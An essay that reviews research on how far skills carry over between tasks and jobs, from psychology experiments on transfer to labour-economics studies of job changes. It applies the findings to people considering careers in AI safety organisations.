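Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested whether practice at one task improves other tasks that go by the same name, such as "observation" or "attention". The first of their papers covers experiments on six people. In one experiment, people practised judging the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. With one exception, they improved more at judging shapes that resembled the practice rectangles than other shapes.

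Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice spreads only where two tasks contain identical elements. The exception fits this too, because that person had noticed a tendency to guess too low and got used to correcting for it, which works as well for a triangle as for a rectangle. An element can therefore be a habit or a rule as well as a fact about rectangles. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) also counts both ideas and what people see among the features that two tasks can share.

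The theory is hard to use to predict transfer, because almost any two tasks can be described in a way that gives them something in common. A sales pitch and a grant application both involve persuading someone to hand over money. Whether that is enough for a good photocopier salesman to write a good application depends on how much of his success came from skill at persuading people in general and how much from knowing what photocopier buyers worry about.

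Similarity between tasks may not fully explain transfer. Some experiments have found that practice at one task helps with a second more than practice at the second helps with the first. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* that similarity gives no reason to expect this. One possible reason is that the harder task exercises everything the easier one needs, but not the reverse. If skills transfer this way at work, a person who has run a hospital's emergency department might find a small nonprofit's operations easy, while the nonprofit's operations manager would struggle in the hospital.

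### The distance from a sales team to a research team

Barnett and Ceci (2002) argue in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* that a century of debate about far transfer made little progress because researchers were comparing different kinds of transfer, such as transfer to a new subject and transfer to a new place. They therefore describe transfer along nine dimensions, three for what a person has learned and six for the context in which she learns and uses it.

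Marta is a hypothetical manager who leaves a sales team at a software company to run a team of AI safety researchers. The distances in the table are rough judgements.

| Dimension | What changes for Marta | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | A fixed routine for weekly meetings needs little change; a principle such as "find out early who is stuck" needs interpreting | Mixed |
| Change in performance | Better used to mean more sales this quarter; now it means sound and useful results, perhaps a year later | Far |
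| Demands on memory | The calendar reminds her to do appraisals, but nobody tells her that a stalled experiment resembles a stalled deal | Mixed |
| Knowledge domain | From customers and prices to machine learning | Far |
| Physical context | From one office to another | Near |
| Time | A few weeks between the old job and the new one | Near |
| Purpose | Both are paid work, but one earns money and the other produces knowledge | Middling |
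| Social context | She works through a team in both jobs | Near |
| Modality | Mostly talking and writing in both, with more papers and graphs | Near |

The knowledge domain alone suggests that Marta is attempting far transfer, but most of the other rows suggest a shorter distance. The rows don't matter equally, though, so counting them isn't enough to conclude that the move is fairly safe. Suppose Marta runs excellent meetings but can't tell that an experiment is hopeless, and three researchers spend an extra month on it. That wastes about 480 hours of work, far more than better meetings are likely to save in the same month.

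Barnett and Ceci also concluded that estimating a single effect size for far transfer is misguided. If they are right, Marta can't get one number from transfer research for how much of her skill will carry over, though she can learn from it which parts of the move usually go wrong.

### Having the answer without noticing it

A doctor has a patient with a stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. About one person in ten thinks of this unaided.

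In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a story before a problem with the same solution. In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress, but the roads to it are mined so that only small groups can pass safely. He divides his army and sends a small group down each road, and the groups arrive together.

In one experiment, students memorised the general's story along with two irrelevant ones, then tried to solve the medical problem. Gick and Holyoak told 12 of the students that one of the stories might help, and 11 of them found the solution. Of the 15 students given no hint, only 3 did, and two of those gave incomplete answers and said they hadn't considered using the stories. The two groups remembered the general's story equally well. In a further experiment without the irrelevant stories, 43% solved the problem before the hint and 76% after it.

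The groups were small, but the pattern is fairly reliable. Bauernschmidt replicated the effect of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*. According to Pedone (2001), about 30% of people in the original experiments used a very different story without prompting, and roughly another 50% did after a hint. People could apply what they had learned, but without a hint they mostly failed to notice that it was relevant.

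Marta could have the same trouble. In sales she may have learned that people keep a doomed deal alive because they dread telling the boss, and it might not occur to her that researchers keep failing experiments going for the same reason. She has some advantages over the students. She has seen hundreds of deals, while they had read one story, and her new colleagues may give her hints without meaning to. Field context should also help, because she can't recognise a familiar problem in a research team until she knows roughly what the team's problems are.

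In *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) looked for ways to help people notice that a solution they had already seen fits a new problem. They gave some students two stories with the same solution and asked them to describe what the stories had in common. In the second story, a fire chief has a circle of people throw buckets of water at a blaze. Students who compared two stories did better on the new problem than those given only one, and those who described the shared idea well did better still.

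Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, then tested whether this improvement would last. When students tackled the medical problem straight after reading two such stories, 47% of those who had compared the stories solved it without a hint, against 16% of those who had only read and summarised them. With half an hour of an unrelated questionnaire in between, the figures were 11% and 10%, no better than with no story at all. After a week and a change of room, they were 7% and 6%.

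Catrambone and Holyoak eventually got students to use the idea after a week and in a new setting, but it took three stories, detailed questions about what they shared, and a medical problem reworded to bring out the resemblance. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) describe comparing examples as the best-established way of getting people to apply an idea elsewhere, and note that people often study cases one at a time. Most people at work do the same. A manager who has run teams in two industries, and has tried to work out why the same method succeeded in one and failed in the other, is probably better prepared for a third than someone who has spent twice as long in a single firm. This is a guess based on experiments that lasted about an hour, but acting on it takes little effort.

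People can also carry over the wrong lesson. In another of the 1980 experiments, students first suggested their own plans for the general. Of the 24 who proposed sending small groups down one road in succession, 10 went on to suggest spreading the ray treatments over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. That doesn't work, because the rays still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. A familiar solution can also keep people from thinking of others. In a separate experiment, 28% of students who hadn't read a story proposed protecting the healthy tissue, for example by making it less sensitive, compared with 2% of those who had read the general's story. If Marta brings in quarterly targets because they worked in sales, she may get more papers of lower quality, and be slower than a newcomer to think of another approach.

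### Training that was supposed to make people smarter

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of cognitive ability, or seven to eight IQ points. This may be because chess improves the mind in general, as many people hope difficult activities do, or because clever people are more likely to take up chess. Experiments can separate the two explanations by teaching one group chess and comparing that group with one that didn't learn it.

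In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) combined experiments of this kind on children and young adolescents. They also covered music lessons and training in working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it.

| Training | Average gain in other abilities, in standard deviations | Compared with children who did nothing special | Compared with children who did another activity |
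|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chess | 0.34 | – | 0.10, from a single study |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The last column matters most. Children who start something new may do better on a test because they are excited or expect to improve. An active control group, which does a different activity for the same time, gets these benefits too, so any remaining difference is more likely to come from the training itself. The gain from music training falls from the equivalent of nearly four IQ points to less than half a point when the comparison is with an active control group. Near transfer does not shrink in this way, since working memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by about 0.45 standard deviations with either kind of control group.

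Sala, Aksayli and colleagues later combined 14 such analyses, with 332 samples and nearly 22,000 participants in total. These included research on adults, older people and video games. The average far transfer effect was 0.12 standard deviations before corrections. It was zero when they used only active control groups and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. They also found no real differences between types of training, which they took as evidence against the view that some programmes must work even if the average one doesn't.

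*The Effects of Working Memory Training on Brain Activity* cites a meta-analysis in which the type of control group made no difference to the overall effect of training. But the same review calls the evidence for far transfer practically non-existent, especially on realistic tasks, so researchers disagree mostly about why some studies find gains. *Training Willpower* counts 16 meta-analyses of training in mental control, of which ten found near transfer and only four found far transfer.

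Newer results are mixed. *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* reports a lasting far transfer effect of 0.02 across five trials with 397 participants, all with mild cognitive impairment, and no detectable improvement in everyday functioning in three trials. However, *A comparison of single-domain and multidomain executive functions cognitive training* reports that older adults who trained several kinds of mental control improved more than an active control group at remembering to do things, such as buying pens when next at the shops. In *Transfer Effects of Integrated Adaptive Working Memory Training in School-Age Children*, a trial with 89 children, training improved exact calculation but not estimation. The researchers suggest that gains appear where the trained process is also part of the new task, which is close to what Thorndike and Woodworth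 thought.

The training in these studies was short, so the results may not apply to a career. In half of the working memory training that Fu and colleagues analysed, people practised for seven hours or less, while five years in a full-time job is roughly 9,000 hours. But research on experts gives little support for the idea that longer practice transfers better, because much of what experts gain from it is specific knowledge. Chess masters, for example, recognise tens of thousands of arrangements of pieces, which doesn't help them read a budget. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues add that experts do noticeably worse even in a neighbouring part of their own field.

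A more important limitation is that these studies test whether practice at one thing improves general ability. A person can move from one payroll office to another even if it doesn't.

### Rules that people do carry with them

Some teaching carries across subjects. Catrambone and Holyoak cite 1986 work by Fong, Krantz and Nisbett in which people who were taught an abstract rule together with examples spontaneously used it on new problems. The rule was the law of large numbers, which says that a large sample is a better guide than a small one. People reasoned better about everyday problems after learning the rule or studying worked examples, and those who did both reasoned best. It made little difference whether the examples were about the same kind of problem as the test.

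Fong and his colleagues also tested for transfer outside the classroom. They telephoned students taking a statistics course, supposedly to survey their opinions about sport, and asked questions such as why the best newcomer in baseball often has a disappointing second year. Students they called near the end of the course were more likely to mention chance than those they called at the start, though nobody had hinted that statistics was relevant. In a later study, Fong and Nisbett found that some of the benefit in areas not covered by the training disappeared within two weeks, but that trained people still did better than those with no training.

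Longer training seems to work too, if it teaches the right rules. In 1988, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett compared graduate students before and after two years of study. Psychology students, who constantly have to ask whether a difference between groups could be due to chance, improved by roughly 70% at applying such reasoning to everyday problems. Medical students improved less, and law and chemistry students hardly at all. All four groups had been doing demanding intellectual work, so demanding work alone wasn't enough to produce the improvement. The students chose their own subjects, which makes the comparison weaker than an experiment, but it seems unlikely that psychology attracted people who were about to improve at statistics anyway.

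The Good Judgment Project, a group that competed in a forecasting tournament for American intelligence agencies, provides the best evidence from something like real work. It randomly assigned some of its volunteers to less than an hour of training in probability, including how to start from the usual frequency of similar events and how to average several estimates. In each of four years, the trained forecasters' error scores were between 6% and 11% lower than those of untrained ones. That is a small improvement, but a large one for so little training. The trained forecasters applied the same rules to elections, wars and currencies, but these were all forecasting questions with clear answers, which most decisions at work never get.

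These results are consistent with the failures of chess and memory training. A rule about samples applies to a baseball season and a drug trial for the same reason, so the rule is the identical element they share. It also helps that statistics teachers state the rule outright, whereas chess teachers leave children to discover whatever chess has in common with arithmetic. For an aspiring AI safety researcher, this suggests that statistics and experimental design are safer to learn before choosing a topic than "analytical thinking", which many jobs claim to teach.

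### Which aptitudes this rescues

Aptitude-first planners can accept nearly all the negative evidence. Karnofsky claimed that a good manager can manage elsewhere, which requires only that enough of the same tasks come up again, not that managing a restaurant makes a person cleverer. The relevant questions for any aptitude are how much of the new job the person has already practised and how serious it would be if she failed at the rest.

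Operations skills carry over well, because the accounts of an AI safety nonprofit are much like any other firm's. When a new finance manager meets an unfamiliar rule about grants, she can look it up or ask, and a mistake usually costs money that someone can recover. Software engineers also keep most of their skills, because they use the same languages and tools. So do security engineers, although protecting a trained model from a foreign intelligence service is harder than protecting a shop's customer records, and someone who has only done the easier work may overestimate how ready she is.

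The evidence supports only part of the case for management. Hiring, planning, giving criticism and noticing conflict between colleagues are part of managing any team. The ability to judge the work itself does not carry over, and a manager of researchers needs it constantly unless someone else does the judging. Marta would therefore be a more promising hire for a team where a senior scientist chooses the projects and she manages the people. Karnofsky's example of a manager who moved from technology companies into AI fits this fairly well, since both settings also have technical staff and share much of their vocabulary. It is weaker evidence about moving from a restaurant.

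Communication skill also carries over only in part. Whatever the subject, a writer can cut a paragraph that isn't helping or find an example for an abstract claim, but she has to learn how to write for each new audience. A medical journalist who starts writing about AI for the public keeps more of her skill than one who starts writing memos for legislators, even if the memos are about medicine.

How well research skill carries over depends heavily on which part of research a person has practised. Someone who moves from psychology to AI evaluations can still use her practice in checking whether the sample is large enough and whether something other than the treatment explains the result. But she won't know which evaluations are worth running. Choosing them requires knowledge of earlier work, much of it about attempts that failed, and she won't have gained that from hundreds of hours of choosing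 questions in memory research. In interviews by yams and colleagues, employers likewise found it easier to bring in experimenters from outside than people who set research directions.

Political and community aptitudes transfer least, because much of their value lies in relationships with particular people. Someone building these aptitudes should therefore choose an institution or community more carefully than Karnofsky's general advice implies.

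A person considering a move can check much of this herself. Marta could ask someone who runs a safety research team to go through last week's calendar with her and mark the tasks she has done before, with enough feedback to know she did them well. If 25 of the 40 hours are familiar, she should ask which of the other 15 would cause the most damage if she did them badly. Then she could try one of those tasks, such as reading two research proposals, saying which she would fund, and hearing why an experienced researcher disagrees. This would take an afternoon and tell her more than the general literature on transfer can. Another way to check is to look at records of how people's pay and performance change after they switch jobs.

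### Whether becoming excellent is itself a skill

Some aptitude-first advice goes further and suggests that becoming excellent at anything is good preparation. On this view, a concert pianist who turns to AI safety knows how to become very good at something and can do it again, even though her knowledge of pianos won't be useful.

The obvious evidence for transfer is that people who excel in one field often do well in another. Karnofsky, for example, knew physicists who rapidly became excellent AI scientists. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues attribute this to ability, since people who take in and process information faster are likely to do well at several things. If they are right, the physicists would have become good AI scientists without studying physics, perhaps sooner. Detterman (1993), who was sceptical about transfer altogether, joked that universities are full of professors attempting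 to make one significant transfer.

This dispute matters to a student but not to an employer. Suppose that of 1,000 physics graduates, 100 are excellent physicists, and that half of those would make good AI safety researchers, compared with one in ten of the rest. An employer who can interview only 50 people should interview excellent physicists, whether physics made them good at safety research or only revealed that they would be. But a student deciding whether to spend six years becoming an excellent physicist before turning to AI needs to know which is true. If physics would only reveal her ability, she could find out whether she has it in a year by doing work closer to AI safety.

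Most transfer experiments don't settle the question because they measure how well people do at a second task, not how fast they improve once they start practising it. Thorndike and Woodworth pointed out this limitation at the start. Training in one skill might leave a person no better at another on the first day but able to learn it faster, which is what the pianist's admirers claim. A fair test would be to take applicants who narrowly passed or narrowly failed the audition for a demanding music school, wait ten years, and teach both groups to program. If those who got in learned faster, their musical training would be a likely reason, because the two groups were about equally good to begin with.

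There are reasons to expect a modest effect. The person in the 1901 experiment who learned to correct for guessing too low had discovered something about their own errors, which people take with them to every job. Someone who has missed enough deadlines to know that her projects take twice as long as she expects can use that knowledge in a laboratory as easily as in an orchestra. A pianist may have learned to practise the bars she plays badly instead of the ones she enjoys, and to ask for criticism before a performance. These are rules, much like the one about large samples, and she is more likely to apply them elsewhere if she has put them into words.

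Other things she has learned may get in her way. Musicians get immediate feedback and know what an excellent performance sounds like, while a researcher can work for a year without knowing whether the question was any good. High standards can lead a person to keep polishing a result after colleagues needed it. Much of what helps an excellent person in a new field is the reputation and connections that come from being recognised as excellent, so someone who has only improved a lot can't count on them.

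For a beginner, "become excellent at something AI safety organisations also have to do" is better advice than "become excellent at something". She gives up very little by following it, since she can usually find a version of the work she likes among the tasks these organisations share with others. Singley (1989) observed in *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill* that rapid technological change often penalises people whose skills are narrow and inflexible. That is a reason to learn the rules behind a task as well as the routine, and perhaps to practise it in two different places, but it doesn't make an unrelated skill such as playing the piano a good route into AI safety.

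## How much skill survives a change of employer or occupation

Most labour economists who study what people lose when they change jobs start from a distinction in Gary Becker's *Human Capital* (1964). General training makes a person more productive at any employer, while firm-specific training makes her more productive only at her current one. Becker used the distinction to predict who would pay for each kind of training.

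Suppose a bank can send an accountant on a £6,000 course that will make her worth £3,000 a year more. If the course teaches accounting standards, any other firm would also pay her £3,000 more, so the bank has to match that and never recovers the fee. Becker therefore expected workers to pay for general training themselves, usually by accepting low wages while they learn. If the course teaches the bank's own ledger system, no other firm will pay her more for knowing it, so the bank can raise her pay by £1,500 and keep the other £1,500. Becker expected the two sides to share the cost of this training, because both lose if she leaves. According to *Why do earnings fall with job displacement*, this theory of employer-specific skills is the one economists most often associate with lower earnings after job loss.

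Field context lies somewhere between the two kinds, because many AI safety organisations can use it but few employers outside the field can. An organisation that spends six months teaching it may lose the newcomer to another, so by Becker's reasoning organisations will prefer to hire people who learned it at their own expense. A funder who cares about the whole field loses nothing when a trainee moves within it, which is one good reason for grants, rather than employers, to pay for fellowships.

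### Ordinary skills in unusual proportions

Lazear (2003), in *Firm-Specific Human Capital*, complained that economists had few convincing examples of firm-specific skill and usually mentioned knowing where the toilets are or whom to ask to get something done. In many studies, pay rose almost as much with years at one employer as with years of work in general, but Lazear doubted that people learn as much about their employer's habits as about their trade.

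His alternative is to treat every skill as general but let firms weight skills differently. With two skills, A and B, a worker's value to a firm is

λA + (1 − λ)B

where λ is the weight the firm gives to A, between 0 and 1. The table compares a worker who has 10 units of A and 4 of B with one who has 7 of each.

| Worker's skills | Value where A has weight 0.8 | Value where A has weight 0.4 |
|---|---:|---:|
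| A = 10, B = 4 | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| A = 7, B = 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The first worker loses more than a quarter of her value by moving from the first firm to the second, even though her skills haven't changed and both firms use both of them. Her loss of 2.4 is the difference between the firms' weights, 0.4, times the difference between her two skills, 6. The second worker is equally good at both skills and so is worth the same at any firm.

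Specializing can still be the better choice. The first worker is worth more than the second at any firm that gives A a weight above one half. If she had to choose between the two mixes before knowing whether she would stay at the first firm or move to the second, she should choose 10 and 4 if her chance of staying was above one in four.

In the model, roughly speaking, the surer workers are of staying, the more closely they choose skills that suit their present employer, and the more they lose if they have to leave. A worker who is almost certain to leave prepares for the average job elsewhere instead, and Lazear shows that on average she gains by moving.

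If Nadia, the operations manager who was considering a furniture company, takes the job but means to leave after two years, she should volunteer to hire people and manage budgets, which research nonprofits also need, and let someone else learn the delivery routes. Any adviser would tell her that, but a path-first planner also knows which employers' skill weights to prepare for, and can ask two nonprofits how their operations managers spend the week.

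Lazear's example was a small Silicon Valley company that made tax software. Its managers needed to know some tax law, economics and Java programming. Many employers want each of these skills, but hardly any want all three, so a manager who left would probably have to leave one of them unused. How much she lost would depend on the thickness of the market, meaning how common and easy to find suitable offers are. To show this, Lazear gives a worker two random offers instead of one. She takes the offer from the firm whose weights on the skills are closer to her old employer's, so she loses less.

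AI safety is a thin market, with perhaps 1,100 full-time equivalents spread over many kinds of work. A person who has learned chip design, arms inspection and some diplomacy to verify a treaty on computing power might have only three or four possible employers. If those employers all lose their funding in the same year, she can still work in the chip industry, but her inspection and diplomacy skills will be worth little there. Such combinations become less risky as the field grows.

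Lazear predicted larger losses in new industries for the same reason. He also thought employers would pay for some training that looks general, because workers who can't use the whole combination of skills elsewhere won't want to bear its full cost. A think tank might therefore pay for a lawyer's machine learning course even though thousands of companies value machine learning.

### Industry, occupation or task

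Much of what workers learn at one firm seems to be useful to its competitors too. If skill were mainly tied to firms, people who lost their jobs would lose about as much pay whether or not they stayed in the same industry. *Industry-Specific Human Capital* (Neal, 1995) tested this with the Displaced Worker Surveys, which ask Americans who have lost their jobs about their old and new work. The wage cost of changing industry was strongly related to workers' experience and their years with the old employer. Among those who stayed in the same industry, pay in the new job reflected years at the old firm about as much as an ordinary employee's pay reflects years at the current one.

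*Industry-Specific Capital and the Wage Profile* reached a similar conclusion using two American surveys that follow people over time. Earlier research using one of these surveys had estimated that ten years with an employer raised pay by about 25%. When the paper accounted for total experience in the industry, the gain from staying with one employer almost vanished.

People who leave an industry often leave their occupation too. A nurse who quits healthcare rarely goes on nursing, so a drop in wages that seems to come from leaving the industry may be due to the change of occupation. Kambourov and Manovskii (2009), in *Occupational Specificity of Human Capital*, found that five years in an occupation went with wages 12% to 20% higher, other things being equal. Once they accounted for experience in the occupation, time with an employer or in an industry mattered relatively little for wages.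 An earlier version of the paper used survey files in which coders had reclassified people's old job descriptions. This matters because if a clerk codes the same job differently in different years, the data show a change of occupation that never happened.

Managers may be an exception. Some American estimates that allow for differences between occupations link managers' wage gains mainly to experience in their industry. This is a problem for aptitude-first advisers, who often cite management as a portable skill, although part of the gain may come from contacts or product knowledge rather than management skill.

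Occupational titles are also a crude guide to what people do. A carpenter changes occupation whether he becomes a cabinet maker or a baker, but as a cabinet maker he can still use most of his skills. In *Human capital specificity*, Poletaev and Robinson used an official American dictionary of occupations to score every job on four basic skills, then measured how much jobs differed in those skills. Among workers displaced between 1984 and 2000, wage losses were more closely related to changes in this mix of skills than to changes in industry or occupation code.

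When a change of skill mix came with large losses, the new job generally required much less skill than the old one. An engineer who drives a delivery van after her factory closes still knows engineering but is no longer paid for it. Part of the measured loss therefore comes from skills that people still have but aren't using, so the loss is a poor guide to how well they would do in a job that needed those skills.

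Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, measured the distance between occupations in more detail. They used German social security records from 1975 to 2001, covering more than 100,000 workers, and surveys from four periods in which about 30,000 employees reported which of 19 tasks they did at work, such as repairing, selling, teaching and planning. They then described each occupation by the share of its workers who did each of the 19 tasks.

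Two occupations are close if these numbers are in similar proportions. The measure is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. It is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if the occupations have no tasks in common. The table shows the calculation with three tasks and invented shares.

| Occupation | Organise staff | Negotiate | Program | Distance from the first |
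|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Operations manager, logistics | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Operations manager, research nonprofit | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Research engineer | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.59 |

Multiplying the first two rows' figures task by task and adding the products gives 1.01. Dividing that by the product of the arrows' lengths, 1.05, gives 0.96, and subtracting 0.96 from 1 gives the distance of 0.04. In the German data, the closest pair was paper processing and printing, at 0.002, and the most distant was banking and unskilled construction work. The average distance was 0.24.

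Gathmann and Schönberg assume that people keep more of their task-specific skill the shorter the distance between their old and new occupations. Someone who has spent five years in one occupation and moves a distance of 0.2 starts with the equivalent of roughly four years' practice at the tasks of the new one. She also loses some skill that is useful only in the old occupation, but keeps her general experience whichever occupation she moves to.

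The estimates fit this picture fairly well. People moved to similar occupations much more often than they would have if their moves had depended only on the number of jobs in each occupation. Among university graduates, the correlation between pay before and after a move was about 0.35 for the most similar moves and close to zero for the most distant ones. What graduates learned over their first ten years of work could be expected to raise their wages by about 36%. Task-specific skill accounted for about 40% of that growth, general experience for a little under half, and skill tied to a single occupation for only 14%. In the published version, Gathmann and Schönberg (2010) put the task-specific share of wage growth at up to 52%.

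They also calculated how far a graduate's wage would fall if her employer closed after she had spent ten years in her occupation. It would fall by 12.3% if she moved to a very similar occupation and by 30.1% if she moved to a very different one. These figures are based on estimates that each year of practice adds about 1% to pay through experience in the occupation itself and 2.3% through experience in its tasks. With either move, she would lose all of the occupation gain, which is about 10% after ten years. She would also lose a tenth of the 23% task gain if the new occupation were very similar, or nearly nine tenths of it if the new occupation were very different.

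If the same rates hold early in a career, a graduate with two years in her occupation would lose only about 6% by making the distant move. That is a reason to try different kinds of work early, and people seem to do so. As graduates gained experience, they moved between more similar occupations, and the average distance of a move fell by 0.16 over ten years.

The sample included only men in West Germany who started work in 1975 or later and excluded civil servants and the self-employed, so it is weak evidence about a career in government. A more useful finding for someone considering operations work is that people in the same occupation did much the same tasks whichever industry they were in. An operations manager who changes industry may therefore move only a short distance, much as the table suggests.

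But the measure doesn't capture how well people do a task or how much they have to know to do it. It counts organising 15 drivers and organising 15 interpretability researchers as the same task. None of the 19 tasks is deciding which research would reduce the risk from AI, so the measure would not detect a lack of field context. Marta, the sales manager who wants to run a research team, would learn more from going through a research manager's calendar.

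### Why a pay cut isn't a loss of skill

Wages are a poor measure of how much good someone does. A security engineer who leaves a bank for a nonprofit may take a 40% pay cut because the nonprofit has less money, even though she is just as skilled as before. Someone who moves between two AI companies may keep all her pay while working on a product that doesn't improve safety. The studies use wages because records of them exist and because competing employers tend to pay more for people who produce more. Wage changes give some idea of how much of a person's usefulness to employers survives a move, but they don't show whether she should make it.

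Suppose the engineer became 30% less effective by moving, about as much as the German graduate loses in pay on the distant move. She would still do more good if the same work did more than 1.43 times as much good in the new job as in the old one. Anyone who thinks that preventing the theft of AI models matters twice as much as preventing bank fraud should accept that loss. The loss would mainly affect whether she got the job, since the employer could choose someone whose previous job was more similar and who had lost less.

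People who change jobs are not a random sample of workers. Most of those who move voluntarily have an offer that both they and the employer expect to be a good fit. If 100 marketing managers apply to AI safety organisations, ten are hired and eight of those do well, we still know very little about how the other 90 would have done. Displaced workers, by contrast, may have to take whatever job they can find before their savings run out. Gathmann and Schönberg tried to deal with this selection by looking separately at people whose workplaces had closed, since closures affect good and bad workers alike, but those people still had some choice about where to go next.

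Someone planning a move into AI safety usually has a job already and months to prepare. She can turn down a job that would waste her skills, so she will probably lose less than a displaced worker with the same background. But she shouldn't assume she would do as well as the people she meets at conferences who have made the same move, because most of those who failed have left the field and no longer attend.

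### Analysts, surgeons and executives who moved

Boris Groysberg of Harvard Business School and several colleagues studied performance directly, using analysts who advise investors on shares. The magazine *Institutional Investor* ranks these analysts every year by surveying the investors. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) covers 1,052 star analysts at 78 investment banks between 1988 and 1996. The performance of those who changed banks fell by about 20% on average and hadn't recovered five years later.

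An analyst seems to need little beyond a telephone, a spreadsheet and her own judgement, and those who moved usually kept covering the same industry, so the distance between their old and new jobs would be close to zero on the German measure. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) examines what did change when they moved.

| Move | Change in performance |
|---|---|
| To a bank with weaker resources | Among the largest declines |
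| Alone, without teammates | Among the largest declines |
| To a bank with similar resources | A decline for about two years |
| To a bank with better resources | No significant decline |
| Together with teammates | No significant decline |

Some of the skill had apparently belonged to the team, or had depended on the bank's other researchers and its sales staff. Some of the decline may also reflect how the magazine measured performance. Investors vote for analysts they hear from, and a bank with fewer salespeople gets an analyst's reports to fewer investors, so she could lose votes even if her forecasts were as good as ever. In *Chasing Stars* (2010), Groysberg reports that women who moved generally kept up their performance better than men, and suggests that the women had relied more on clients and contacts outside the bank.

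A researcher who leaves a large AI company for a five-person nonprofit is making the kind of move that hurt analysts' performance most. At the company she could use thousands of chips and ask an engineer down the corridor why her training run had crashed. Before accepting, she should work out which of her results she could have produced without that support. If two or three colleagues would come with her, the analysts' experience suggests she might avoid much of the loss.

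Surgeons provide a cleaner comparison, because many operate at more than one hospital during the same few months. Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, examined 38,577 heart bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals in Pennsylvania. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, they found that a surgeon's patients were less likely to die at a hospital where the surgeon had recently operated more often. Recent operations at other hospitals made no significant difference.

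The person and the procedure were the same, so general ability can't explain the pattern. More likely, the surgeon gets used to particular equipment, and the surgeon, nurses and anaesthetists get used to one another. Surgeons still bring their years of training to a new hospital, and the study measured only the added benefit of recent practice. An experienced operations manager who joins a new organisation likewise keeps her basic competence but may need some months with her new colleagues to work as well as she did in her last job. Someone who gives one day a week to each of five organisations may never reach that level at any of them.

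Top managers have more general jobs, and General Electric was famous for training them. In *Are Leaders Portable?* (2006), Groysberg, McLean and Nohria followed 20 of its executives who went on to run other companies between 1989 and 2001. The new company's share price usually rose when the appointment was announced. Over the following years, though, the results depended heavily on whether the executive's experience matched what the company needed, as when someone who knew how to cut costs joined a company that had to cut them. Shareholders did about 14% a year better than expected where the experience matched and about 40% a year worse where it didn't.

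Twenty companies is a small sample, share prices depend on much besides the chief executive, and one or two collapses could explain much of the difference. Still, "management" probably covers several skills that companies need at different times. AI safety organisations have been growing quickly, so a manager who has taken a company from 10 people to 50 has probably practised more of what they need than one who has kept a department of 500 within its budget. Karnofsky recommended small, growing organisations because people learn a lot there, and the General Electric example suggests that those lessons are also more likely to fit the next job.

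### Skills that keep their value

A skill can move with a person to a new job and still lose value because the work has changed. *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) compared the skills that American employers asked for in online job advertisements in 2007 and 2019. Skill requirements had changed much faster in some occupations, particularly technical ones. Graduates in computer science, engineering and business started with a large pay advantage over other graduates, but it shrank rapidly as they got older. An earlier version of the study estimated that computer science and engineering graduates lost more than half of that advantage in roughly their first ten years of work. They also tended to leave the fastest-changing occupations as they gained experience.

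Deming and Noray explain this as a race between learning and obsolescence. If a worker learns 10 units of skill a year, and a fifth of what she already knew goes out of date each year, she has about 34 units after five years and about 45 after ten. A colleague with five years' experience therefore has about three quarters as much skill as one with ten. If only a twentieth went out of date each year, a worker would have about 45 units after five years and about 80 after ten, so the less experienced colleague would have little more than half as much.

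Experience is therefore worth less in a fast-changing field, which helps newcomers. But a technical skill can also lose much of its value while someone waits for the right opening. An aptitude-first planner who learns machine learning in 2026 and hopes to apply it to AI safety in 2034 will have to keep learning throughout, even if AI systems don't change the demand for the skill. The engineers in the study didn't necessarily get worse at their jobs, though, since their pay advantage could also shrink if other graduates' pay rose faster.

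Social skills seem to have become more valuable over the same period. In *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017), Deming found that the share of American employment in jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points between 1980 and 2012, while the share in jobs requiring much mathematics but little interaction shrank by 3.3 points. Employment and wages grew especially strongly in jobs that required both.

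Deming's explanation is that social skills make it easier for colleagues to divide up work. For example, Ana might take two days to analyse a set of results and four to write them up, while Ben takes four days to analyse and two to write. If each completes one project alone, each works for six days. If Ana does both analyses and Ben does both write-ups, each works for four days, so they save time if explaining things to each other takes each of them less than two days. People who understand each other quickly might need only half a day, while those who don't might be better off working separately. On this account, social skills are most valuable to people who also have other skills their colleagues can use, and a researcher doesn't have to choose between the two.

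Deming's results are good evidence that employers reward social skills, but not that a job can teach them. Deming measured social skills with surveys that asked people how outgoing they had been as children and young adults, and whether they had joined clubs and sports teams at school. Someone who was shy at 18 can't infer from these results that five years in sales would give her the same advantage as someone who was already outgoing.

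In *Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Hosseinioun, Neffke and colleagues use American survey data on the skills that occupations require to infer which skills depend on others. Suppose that out of 100 occupations, 80 require critical thinking, 20 require programming, and 19 require both. Then 95% of programming occupations require critical thinking, but only 24% of critical-thinking occupations require programming. They infer from an imbalance like this that programming builds on critical thinking and not the other way round.

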